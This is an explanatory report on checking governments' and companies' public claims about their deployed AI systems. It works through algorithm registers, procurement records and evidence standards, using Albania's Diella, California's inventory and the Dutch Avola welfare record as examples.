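# Verifying what governments and firms claim their deployed AI systems do

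## What can be wrong with a claim about an AI system

Governments and companies regularly make public claims about the AI systems they use. A welfare agency might say that a program helps its staff find fraud, or a company might tell hospitals that its software reads scans as well as a doctor does. These claims cover which systems an organisation has, what they decide, how well they work and how people supervise them. Verifying a claim means comparing it with evidence that does not rest only on the organisation's word.

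There are now many public claims about AI systems to verify. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public lists of their AI systems in September 2020, probably the first in the world according to *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020). *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) collected 8,368 entries from such lists, covering 72 countries. The US federal list alone grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Disclosure is still patchy. The Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) found that 58% of countries have some framework on AI transparency, but that governments often do not hold their own systems to the same standard.

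### The basic terms

A deployed system is an AI or algorithmic system in real use, rather than one that is planned, piloted or retired. Proof of deployment shows that a system is used on real cases, but not how well it handles them. Official definitions can be looser. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's rules for federal agencies, counts a use as operational if the agency is actively authorising it or using it. Under that wording, a program that an agency has approved but nobody uses could count as operational.

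An algorithm register (American agencies call theirs an inventory) is a public list in which organisations describe the algorithmic systems they use. Each system's entry is called a record. A register shows what an organisation was willing to say about a system on a given date. As Das and Guha stress, it is not a census, because somebody chose which systems to include and which questions to ask about them.

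A freedom-of-information request is a legal request for documents held by a public body. It can show what officials bought, what the supplier promised and whether anyone tested the product, if this was recorded.

An outside test is done by someone who sees only a system's inputs, outputs or results. It can show how the system treats the cases tried. Auditors call the usual form black-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. AI is well suited to such tests because an auditor can run the same job applications through a program as often as they like. Testing human recruiters the same way would mean gathering everyone involved in hiring and watching them judge a stack of applications.

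An inspection is an examination with access to code, data, logs or staff. It can show why a system behaves as it does and reveal faults that no one thought to test for. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain that examining outputs alone is not enough because there are too many possible inputs to try and the tester cannot separate the model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

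### Six ways in which a claim and the facts part

The examples in this list are invented.

1. The organisation does not disclose the system. *A city housing office ranks applicants with a scoring program that appears on no public list.*
2. The organisation announces a system that is not in use. *A minister says that AI screens customs declarations, while the program is still with its developers.*
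3. People do work that the organisation credits to AI. *A firm sells "automatic" invoice reading, and clerks in another country type in the figures.*
4. The system decides, although the organisation says that it only advises. *A fraud score is "guidance for caseworkers", but payment stops by itself whenever the score passes 80.*
5. The system performs worse than stated. *A brochure promises 95% accuracy, and in the hospital that bought the tool it is right three times in four.*
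6. Human oversight exists on paper only. *An officer must approve every refusal, and approves 400 an hour.*

Governments can fail to disclose systems they use, as happened in California. A 2023 state law requires an annual list of "high-risk" automated systems in state agencies, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on education, credit or criminal justice. For the first list, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies answered, and none reported such a system. Seventeen months later, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use under the same legal definition. The corrections department had been running one of them, the prisoner-assessment software COMPAS, for at least a decade, according to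 CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The technology department attributes the change to examining the answers more thoroughly the second time and meeting agencies to question them. If so, the first count was zero mostly because nobody had followed up on the survey.

When an announcement overstates how much AI is in use, it is harder to hold anyone responsible, because the underlying record is often accurate. Among the records in Das and Guha's collection that give a stage, 49.5% describe operational systems, 26.9% systems in development, 16.6% pilots and 6.5% retired systems. In the US inventory, 44.6% are in development. The problem arises when someone quotes the total, which combines these stages. The 2025 federal total of about 3,600 "AI use cases", reported by FedScoop, includes pre-deployment projects and pilots as well as working systems, and roughly 9% of the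 entries are retired.

Hidden human labour is one form of what regulators call AI washing, a firm's false or exaggerated statements about its use of AI. Testing a system from outside is a weak way to detect hidden labour, because a careful clerk and a good program may return the same answer.

Whether a system advises or decides depends on how its output is used, and a single record can describe it as doing both. California's corrections department uses the California Static Risk Assessment, which rates people from 1 to 5 on their criminal history, age and gender. Under "benefits", the department writes that the scores "help guide" parole supervision. Under "decision made", it reports that a score of 5 bars a person from the community reentry programmes and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. The department cannot change an automated score; anyone who disputes one must appeal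 to the county that reported the criminal history. With COMPAS, which the department also uses, a counsellor can override the result by hand. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found milder cases in Canada's federal register, where tools highlight "essential details" or propose a next step to an officer who formally keeps the decision. The paper argues that such tools can nudge staff towards a preferred outcome, especially where managers measure speed. This is an inference from the register's wording, as the study did not observe staff at work.

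Claims about an AI system's performance often contain too little information to check. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets, forms on which companies selling AI to American state and local governments answer 23 standard questions. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results. Others gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test.

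Even a correct figure can mislead. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that differed in such things as the instructions and the form of the answer. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels in different set-ups. Leaving out those questions raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. The exact numbers come from one task and an older model, so they should not be assumed to apply to current systems. But for any classifier, the model's name and an accuracy score are not enough to establish how a particular case will be labelled.

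Paper oversight is probably the most convenient of the six gaps, because a sentence about a responsible human is easy to write. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title word for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look safe without explaining what the human does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person can be a required step in every decision and still provide no meaningful oversight, if all they do is rubber-stamp. Readers can seldom tell the difference from public records. In the US inventory, Das, Vashistha and their co-authors found that entries often named who could review an output but rarely explained how officers weighed it against other evidence. Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses. Technical choices can also affect how much humans review. In Yorke's experiment, a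 rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer would have flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. Part of that spread may come from the way Yorke extracted the scores, but an organisation that promises "human review of uncertain cases" has to make the same kind of choice.

### Why the gaps arise without deceit

Some organisations lie. Most of the gaps above need no lie, though, and an outsider who assumes one will ask the wrong questions.

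Many problems with these claims come from definitions. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories of AI uses. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. In California, six agencies reported high-risk systems, then withdrew them after rereading the law. The Department of Rehabilitation, for example, concluded that its process used only "compilations of data", which the law exempts. The technology department agreed with all six agencies, and they may well be right. Categories also change. Das and colleagues linked the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories and found that, of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category in 2025. The agencies no longer had to report on impact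 assessments, monitoring and appeals for those 44 uses, and for most of them the agency gave either no reason for the change or a template sentence.

A claim can also be unreliable because it depends on a vendor. Public bodies buy most of their AI and describe it using what the seller told them. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their systems, such as the data behind them. Sellers may lack these facts too, because many build on a larger company's model. Several vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not disclose information they had no access to.

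Systems also change after someone has described them. A supplier can update a model without changing the product name, and the agency's staff can alter the instructions or the threshold, before the record's next yearly revision. Outsiders will struggle to notice these changes because the federal inventories have no identifiers that last from one year to the next, and OMB allows agencies to remove the ID column from the public version.

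Vendors describe their systems in more flattering terms when the description also serves as publicity. Potential customers can search the completed FactSheets, and one vendor told the interviewers that the aim was to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form. As a result, a document that buyers hoped to use for risk assessment contains phrases such as "revolutionize government operations".

Vendors and agencies also have reasons to withhold information. Vendors fear that whatever they give a public body will reach a competitor through a records request. One said "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act. The federal inventory of AI uses excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies may withhold a use where the law permits, but OMB forbids doing so merely to avoid embarrassment.

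Fear of liability makes people vague and gives them a reason to mention a human. European data protection law attaches special safeguards to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a human sign-off can exempt a decision from them. Wilson and colleagues see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. A lawyer may be right to advise a client to write "a member of staff makes the final decision", and the sentence may be true, but it gives little evidence of whether that member of staff ever disagrees with the system.

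### The order of work

Checkers review records before they test the system, because reviewing records takes little effort and often settles the matter. If the register lists a program as retired, they don't need to test it. Suppose a benefits office announces, "AI helps our caseworkers to find fraud, with 95% accuracy."

1. State the claim. Break the sentence into parts that evidence could contradict: which program, in which offices, since when, 95% of what, and what happens to a payment after a high score.
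2. Look it up. A register record may give the system's stage, its supplier and its stated purpose. If the register ought to cover the program and does not, that is already a finding.
3. Obtain documents. The contract, the test reports and the staff manual show what the office bought and what it told its caseworkers to do with a score.
4. Test. Run cases with known answers through the program, or compare its past flags with what investigators later established. Where outputs cannot settle the question, ask for an inspection.
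5. Check the human part. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) has a sensible list: how often reviewers reject or correct an output and why, how long they take, what training they have had and whether they are free to refuse. A high correction rate is not proof of good review, so somebody also has to read individual cases.
6. Confirm that the system tested is the one in use. This comes last but needs preparation from the start, with a note of the version, the settings and the date of every test. Yorke repeated one set-up about five months after the main experiment, under a provider's general model name and not a dated version, and so could not separate the effect of the set-ups from changes over time.

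## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be tested

Stating the claim, the first step in that order, takes longest when the announcement is grand. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system that appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Diella would oversee all public procurement (everything the state buys), according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Rama promised public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to AP News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Some parts of such an announcement can be true while others are false, and they need different evidence.

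### Six claims and what would settle them

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | An outsider uses it or watches it run | Its owner or supplier admits that nobody has built it yet |
| It is in use, in a named place, since a given date | Dated logs that match real cases from that place | Staff there handled the cases of that period without it |
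| It informs, recommends or decides | Case files with the system's output and what happened next | For "only informs": cases that closed with no human step. For "decides": outcomes that staff had settled beforehand |
| It handles a stated number of cases | A log that an outsider can count, with a definition of "case" | The total exceeds the office's caseload, or includes trial runs |
| It reaches a stated performance | A test on cases with known answers, drawn from the office's own work | A clearly lower score on such a test |
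| Named people can overrule it | Their names, their written authority and real cases in which they changed the result | The software offers no way to change a result, or managers forbid it |

The second claim needs both a place and a date, because otherwise one trial in one office would make it true. The three verbs in the third claim are easy to confuse. Suppose a bidder for a road contract submits an expired tax certificate. A system that informs tells officials that the certificate has expired. A system that recommends proposes that they exclude the bidder. A system that decides excludes the bidder unless someone intervenes. The last claim is only about the power to overrule. Whether reviewers notice errors has to be tested separately.

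### Ranking the evidence

The list below orders evidence from easiest to hardest to fake. Faking it is generally harder when more people would have to take part, and when the checker, rather than the organisation, chooses what to examine.

1. A press statement costs almost nothing to make, unless the law punishes a false one. Repetition adds no weight. Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?* reports as fact that Diella "took over the public procurement management", in an article about a Croatian satire. A statement is worth more when it damages the speaker's own earlier boast.
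2. A contract or manual usually dates from before anyone asked awkward questions, and a contract has a second party who holds a copy. Neither document shows what staff actually do. The Albanian actor Anila Bisha is suing the government over the use of her face and voice for Diella. Her lawyer told the German broadcaster DW that her contract covered a single purpose, and she says nobody told her about a ministerial role. The government says the claim has no basis. The contract should show which uses she agreed to.
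3. A usage log is laborious to invent, because thousands of entries have to agree with emails, payments and case files elsewhere. But the organisation holds the log and can hand over a selection.
4. Observed behaviour means that an outsider sees the system at work. Its value depends on who chose the occasion. When Diella "addressed" parliament on 18 September 2025, members watched a video message, which proves only that somebody made a video. A reporter who opens the chatbot unannounced and types in her own questions learns more.
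5. In a controlled test, the checker prepares cases with known answers and compares them with the system's. To cheat, the organisation would have to learn the cases beforehand or swap in a different system.

The ranking is a rule of thumb, and the strongest evidence in general may be the wrong kind for a particular claim. A controlled test can show that a program recognises forged certificates, but the checker needs the log to establish whether any office used the program last March.

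### When missing records count

A checker often finds no contract, log or register entry. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how likely the checker would be to find a record if the claim were true. Suppose the checker starts by giving a 50% chance that an office uses a system, and suppose an unused system never leaves a record of use. Let *r* be the chance that the checker would find a record if the system were in use. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the office uses the system is (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). The probability falls from 50% to about 5% if *r* is 95%, but only to about 41% if *r* is 30%.

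So it helps to look for records that would have to exist because a law requires them, a payment depends on them, or the organisation has promised them. California's first list was weak evidence because nobody had checked it. Albanian tenders are a better case. In a speech on the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, which the Albanian Government published without a date, Rama promised that every step Diella takes will be auditable and that the process will meet all legal documentation requirements. If that holds, the file for any tender that Diella has evaluated must contain traces of its work. A complete file without such traces would be strong evidence that Diella played no part.

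An agency's failure to answer questions is much weaker evidence than a check that finds no records. For *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper from the European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) sent questions to AKSHI, the state IT agency that built Diella. AKSHI had not replied when the paper came out in May, but this doesn't show whether it has the records. Brojka also advises offices that deploy AI to write down where in the process they use the system, what its role is, who works with it and how they check its accuracy. An office without such notes may simply not have followed this advice.

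### Diella, the minister for tenders

Diella has been the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services, since January 2025, according to the Albanian Government's official profile. Anliker reports in a Swiss newspaper that the first version answered citizens' questions and led them through online services step by step, and that the speaking avatar followed some months later. The profile lists 972,000 interactions by September 2025, or roughly 4,000 a day, but doesn't define an interaction, which could be a whole conversation or a single click. It also lists 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. These should be easier to check, since recipients can look for the seal, but a seal doesn't show that AI did any work on the document.

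The same profile calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", but in law Diella is a project for which the prime minister is responsible. The Albanian Government's own list of the cabinet that took the oath names only Rama and 16 human ministers, with a note beside Rama's name that he is also responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* traces this responsibility to Article 2 of the decree of 12 September 2025 that made Rama prime minister. The president's office described the article as giving the prime minister a specific function at the winning party's proposal, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?*. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Article 100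 of the constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons, and the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an "AI minister" has no constitutional basis.

The use of AI in procurement has a firmer legal basis, which doesn't depend on the title. Brojka describes 2024 amendments to the procurement law that allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions and a related purchasing system, freeze and unfreeze tenders when someone complains, and monitor how suppliers carry out their contracts. The amendments permit these uses without naming a system or requiring anyone to adopt one. Brojka found nothing in them about how the state would buy or monitor such a system, or which institution would be liable for faults.

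Anliker reports that AKSHI developed the chatbot with Microsoft. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, also names OpenAI as a source of the technology. In October 2025, DW found an avatar that greeted users with simple answers, and no evidence that it had any real part in decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told the broadcaster that Diella was "just a chatbot", and the government had given no details of its training data, code or human supervision. Brojka understands that AKSHI will procure a different AI system for tenders. If so, the name Diella covers both a working chatbot and a planned procurement system, and evidence about the chatbot is of little use in assessing the planned system.

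Rama's statements are the best evidence on whether the procurement system exists. In the anniversary speech, he said that moving the whole procurement process to AI was at an "advanced stage", with a very high percentage of the work no longer involving people. At a 2026 press conference, published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, he described an earlier stage. Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had just approved them without objections, and the government was ready to start building. In July he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, according to Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026). On 17 November 2026, he said that the government was ready to begin work on the new system and that Diella "is being prepared" to offer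 solutions for every part of the process, according to the Albanian transcript in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

These statements can be compatible, since a government that has digitised more than 40 public registers and finished its specifications might fairly call its preparations advanced. But a system that developers have not started building cannot already be doing most of the work. The November statement is stronger evidence than an ordinary press statement because Rama had good reason to present the project as further along.

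This leaves no tender that Diella can be shown to have evaluated or decided. In his speeches, Rama says it will collect companies' documents from the registers, draft specifications, calculate price limits and evaluate bids. A company may well have attached a certificate with Diella's seal to a bid, and a defender of the announcement could say that Diella had "touched" that tender, but that would be very different from overseeing procurement.

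Human control of Diella is also still only a plan. Rama says that the competent commission will keep the final decision. McCarthy Tétrault, a law firm, describes a design in which a procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official. Nobody can check either statement against practice until the system handles real bids.

On 16 December 2025, Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors announced findings about rigged tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, and two senior officials were put under house arrest, the Tirana Times reports. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted nobody, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, although the headline of Pérez's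 article describes the AI minister herself as caught in the scheme. The case still matters for verification because, if AKSHI alone keeps the logs of a future procurement system, outsiders have good reason to want a copy held elsewhere.

The government has not made clear which model the procurement system will use, who will supply it, or whether it will share anything with the chatbot beyond the name. It is also unclear whether anyone has tried a prototype on past tenders, a test that would take little effort and be informative. IntelliNews noted in August that how Diella would oversee tenders was still not fully set out. The November event added a second assistant, "Gjoni", which will join Diella soon, according to the public broadcaster's report, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026).

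### An adviser and two board members

In March 2023 Nicolae Ciucă, then prime minister of Romania, introduced ION as an honorary adviser to the government. The government said ION would gather what Romanians wrote on social networks and in messages to its website, and pass on their main concerns. An outsider could partly check these claims about inputs by sending in messages and asking for the summaries. Calling ION an adviser also implies that it influences decisions. To confirm that, a checker would need a summary that reached ministers before a decision and some sign that they used it. The date matters as well, because Ciucă left office that June and the next prime minister may not have read ION's summaries.

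Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL had joined its board with an equal vote on investments. A company director in Hong Kong has to be a person or another company, so VITAL could not hold that office. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later explained that the board treated it as a member with observer status and would not invest in a company against its analysis. This explanation is easier to test than the announcement, because the use of a veto can be documented. The firm could show the minutes of a meeting at which the partners wanted a deal but dropped it because of VITAL's output. If there was never such a deal, the veto may have been real but made no difference.

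In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a full vote. Boards normally record votes in their minutes, so missing records of SKAI's votes would be strong evidence against the claim. Even complete minutes would not show who wrote the question put to SKAI, which documents it received, or whether anyone ran it several times before choosing an answer.

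### Wording that no evidence can settle

Job titles are the least testable part of these announcements. "Minister", "adviser" and "board member" imply the powers of a human office without specifying which of them the software has. Verbs such as "oversee", "support" and "help" are nearly as hard to test. "Oversees procurement" could describe a system that emails an official a weekly list of tenders or one that can block a contract. The checker has to ask the organisation which action it means. If the organisation won't say, the fair verdict is that it has made no checkable claim, which is different from having made a false one.

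No audit can verify an absolute promise, such as tenders that are 100% free of corruption, because successful bribery leaves few traces. Auditors can measure competition, though. Rama reports that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, against an EU average of 32.3%, and that procedures negotiated directly without competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4%. These figures predate the AI system, so they aren't evidence that it works, but they give a baseline for later comparison. The baseline is imperfect because colluding firms can arrange for several bids.

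A claim that a system is "fully auditable" becomes testable once the organisation says who may audit it, which records they will get and how soon. A promise about the future needs a specific date. The Media and Information Agency's government page *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* gives the economy minister's aim of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show which year is meant. Rama's July timetable is easier to test. If it holds, anyone can ask in 2028 for a list of the tenders that the system has handled, pick twenty and request the files.

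## Reading a register record and testing whether it is true

Once a claim is specific enough to test, the checker can look it up in a register. But the organisation that uses the system normally writes the record too, so a record that agrees with a press release may only be repeating the same claim.

### How the registers work

Amsterdam and Helsinki started in 2020 with short, voluntary lists. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted five entries in Helsinki, mostly for chatbots, and three in Amsterdam. One Amsterdam system used object detection to control parking, one sorted complaints about public spaces by keyword, and one estimated the probability that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists. Each entry briefly described how and why the city used the system.

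The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes its standard record, which has four parts: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Officials must state whether a system is self-learning. The record has no field for training data, only a free-text field called "data" that doesn't separate training data from the data the system processes in daily use. Agencies may register a system before they deploy it, but don't have to.

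The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) provides a template and rules for publishing records of public-sector algorithmic tools. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers departments and those arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that serve or regularly deal with the public. These organisations must publish a record for any tool, from the pilot stage onwards, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly.

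Under the scope rule, whether a tool needs a record depends on what it is used for, not on how advanced it is. Software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms for a public service, because a misread form could prevent somebody from getting the service, but not if it digitises an archive. A model that forecasts total demand for a service also needs no record, since it makes no decisions about individuals.

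The UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes two tiers in an ATRS record. Tier 1 explains to the general public in a few sentences what the tool does and why. Tier 2, for readers such as journalists and civil society groups, has fields for the responsible owner, the supplier, the tool's place in the decision process, human review, staff training, appeals, models, data, risks and impact assessments.

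The exemptions follow freedom-of-information law. Officials imagine that somebody has requested the complete record. They publish what they would release, remove or make less specific any passages they would black out, and publish nothing if they could not confirm that the tool exists. The policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" and a reason where officials withhold a whole field, but in most cases it lets them give a broader description instead. Readers therefore can't tell whether an official left a field vague to protect a secret or through carelessness.

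### Who writes a record and who checks it

In the UK, the organisation that uses the tool appoints someone to lead work on the record. This person collects information from operational staff, data scientists and suppliers, and may need approval from lawyers, press officers and senior managers. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. The central ATRS team then checks that a general reader can understand the text and that the organisation has completed all applicable fields. The guidance says this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". The process does not require anyone to run the tool or compare the record with case files.

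Neither the guidance nor the policy names a penalty for a false record. The guidance warns organisations that publication may attract press attention, so the main risk is probably embarrassment if an outsider finds the error. Other countries are no stricter. Peljto and colleagues point out that the body registering a system is typically the one using it, and that nobody has to verify the entry independently. They also cite Leslie and Selman's 2024 comparison of five jurisdictions, which found no country with comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

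### A welfare record, field by field

Any reader can check some statements in a record, while others require documents, and some are too vague to test. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes examples of each. A Foreign Office tool suggests guidance to British nationals abroad 24 hours a day, which anyone can check by trying it at night. A tool at the vehicle standards agency helps it decide which MOT garages to visit. Checking that would require the garages' scores and a list of visits. Camden Council's RentSense "helps" the council to "quickly identify and support" tenants who fall behind on rent. Hardly any finding could contradict this, because the description doesn't define "quickly" or give a number of tenants.

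Avola is a more serious case. It is a rule engine, software that applies written rules (here the law on welfare benefits) to an applicant's data. Caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use it to assess eligibility. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola's register record without naming the municipality. The table covers the main statements the paper reports.

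| Statement in Avola's record | Kind of statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in use and high-risk | Needs documents | Recent case files with Avola's output; the municipality's definition of "high-risk" |
| It applies certain articles of law | A reader can check part of it | Look up whether the articles govern welfare. Whether Avola applies them correctly needs test cases |
| It uses certain datasets | Needs documents | Data-sharing agreements; an applicant can also request their own data |
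| A caseworker makes the final decision | Needs documents; too vague as a promise of oversight | One case that closed without a human step would refute it. It stays true if caseworkers accept every recommendation |
| People can complain or request documents | A reader can check | Submit a complaint or request, and note who answers and when |
| "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes" | Needs documents | Request both assessments, with their dates and the software version they cover |

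The "Yes" in the last row refers to a fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA) and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The record doesn't show who carried them out or what they found, and "Yes" would be true even if the officials had done the work badly. The municipality let the researchers read the FRAIA. One question was about the measures used to track errors, and the officials had answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The supplier may have tested Avola more thoroughly, but the FRAIA contains no error rate, so the "Yes" is not evidence of accuracy.

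A reader can also check whether the fields of a record agree. The UK guidance includes a completed example about an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate school places. In one field, the tool "assigns" each child to a school; in another, it makes a recommendation that staff review; and in a third, it makes about 3,000 decisions a year. The developer is the council in one field and a supplier in another. Since the government's own example contains these inconsistencies, similar ones are probably common in real records, and a checker can usefully ask about them.

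The example also shows that a number isn't always enough to test a claim. The council requires a "demographic parity" above 0.85 for sex and religion when it allocates preferred schools. One common definition of this is the ratio between two groups' success rates. Under that definition, the tool would pass if 80% of girls and 69% of boys got their preferred school (69 ÷ 80 = 0.86), but under another it might fail. The council also counts how often staff override the tool, but the example doesn't include the count.

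### What informed readers found missing

De Troya and colleagues then asked people who know the welfare system what Avola's record had left out. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organisations. Six of them joined three-hour mapping workshops. De Troya's team had drawn a map of Avola and its surroundings from the record and other public documents. Each workshop participant spent 40 minutes marking what was missing or unclear, then another 40 comparing notes with the group.

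The researchers merged the six maps and used them for a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits, then diagrams who controls what and which information each controller gets back. Next, the analyst looks for actions, or failures to act, that could lead to a loss, and describes how this might happen.

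The analysis identified several hazards that were not visible in the record:

- An ombudsman's researcher noted that a check against government databases could fail because the data are out of date. A caseworker who trusts Avola because it "implements the law" might then refuse benefits to somebody who is entitled to them.
- Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody collects and compares them, a fault that affects many applicants may never reach the developer.
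- An ombudsman may be unable to answer a complaint about how Avola applies the law. The FRAIA mentions "legal tests" before deployment, but doesn't describe them.

These hazards are possible failures, and the study did not show that any had occurred. No benefit claimants, frontline caseworkers or developers took part, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the FRAIA. The best-documented weakness, the missing error rate, came from an internal document rather than the workshops. Still, the participants asked good questions about the record, such as whether the assessments covered the version of Avola now in use. A checker can use the method without the engineering by giving a printed record to a few people who know the work and asking them what is missing.

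### Status, dates and earlier versions

Four checks help to establish whether a record is still current.

1. *Look for outside signs of the status.* ATRS records should show whether a tool is in pilot, in production or retired. A tool marked as retired should have no new contract and no recent decision letters that mention it. A pilot may still affect real people, which is why pilots need records.
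2. *Find out what the date means.* The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*, the searchable list of ATRS records, includes the date of publication and the version of the template. The guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months. An old publication date could belong to a system that has not changed or to a record that everyone has forgotten.
3. *Check which template the authors used.* Version 4 of the ATRS, from May 2025, separates the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in operation. Organisations don't have to rewrite older records just because the template has changed. If an old record does not make this distinction, its authors may never have been asked to.
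4. *Compare earlier versions.* The UK government keeps earlier dated versions of ATRS records in an archive. Where a register has no archive, the checker should save a dated copy on the first visit.

Saving a copy is worthwhile because entries can disappear from a register. Between January and August 2021, while Cath and Jansen were preparing their article for publication, two entries disappeared from the homepage of Amsterdam's register, so a new visitor would not have known they existed. Cath and Jansen could not establish why the city had removed them. One entry described a system for monitoring whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, and its page was still online for anyone who had the address.

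The ideal register would record both when each fact became true and when somebody entered it. Suppose an agency switches off a system in March and updates the record in October. With both dates, a person who received a decision in June can see that the system was already off and that the register was wrong at the time. A 2025 proposal by Lorenz for a German national register includes such a history. Peljto and colleagues could not tell whether either of the two German platforms they examined keeps one.

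Translations need a similar check. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Release notes* for April 2024 announce automatic translation into Frisian and warn that it may contain errors. A checker who needs the exact wording should use the Dutch original.

### What 409 Canadian records contain

A problem in one record may be unique to it, so it helps to read a whole register. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted categories such as status and supplier, and looked for recurring terms in descriptions of the systems' capabilities. They also coded the records with a framework for studying algorithms in public offices, which covers the algorithm itself, the organisation around it and the discretion of its staff. One researcher did the first round of coding,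 and the four authors settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often independent coders would agree, so their interpretations are less reliable than their counts.

Language models and generative AI are among the capabilities that agencies mention most often in the records. Agencies developed 43.3% of the systems themselves and got 38.1% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. The records also list many expected efficiency gains, such as smaller backlogs and lighter workloads, and some of these can be tested. For example, a tool called ProteBee is supposed to cut the time for an analysis by at least half, which an agency could check by timing the work with and without it.

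The register contains much less about the people who use the systems, although 86.3% of the systems are for government employees. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and flags high-risk travellers and goods. Its record includes almost nothing on how officers interpret a flag. For a traveller, the most important fact about the tool is probably whether a flag triggers a compulsory search or is one hint among many. Agencies also rarely describe how they train staff to recognise a system's mistakes.

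Some agencies openly call their system a pilot or an experiment, while others write as if the technology were reliable. The record for a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers refers to what happens "when certain criteria are met", without listing the criteria. Many records mention no risk of error, even for tasks such as classifying or summarising documents, where some errors are inevitable.

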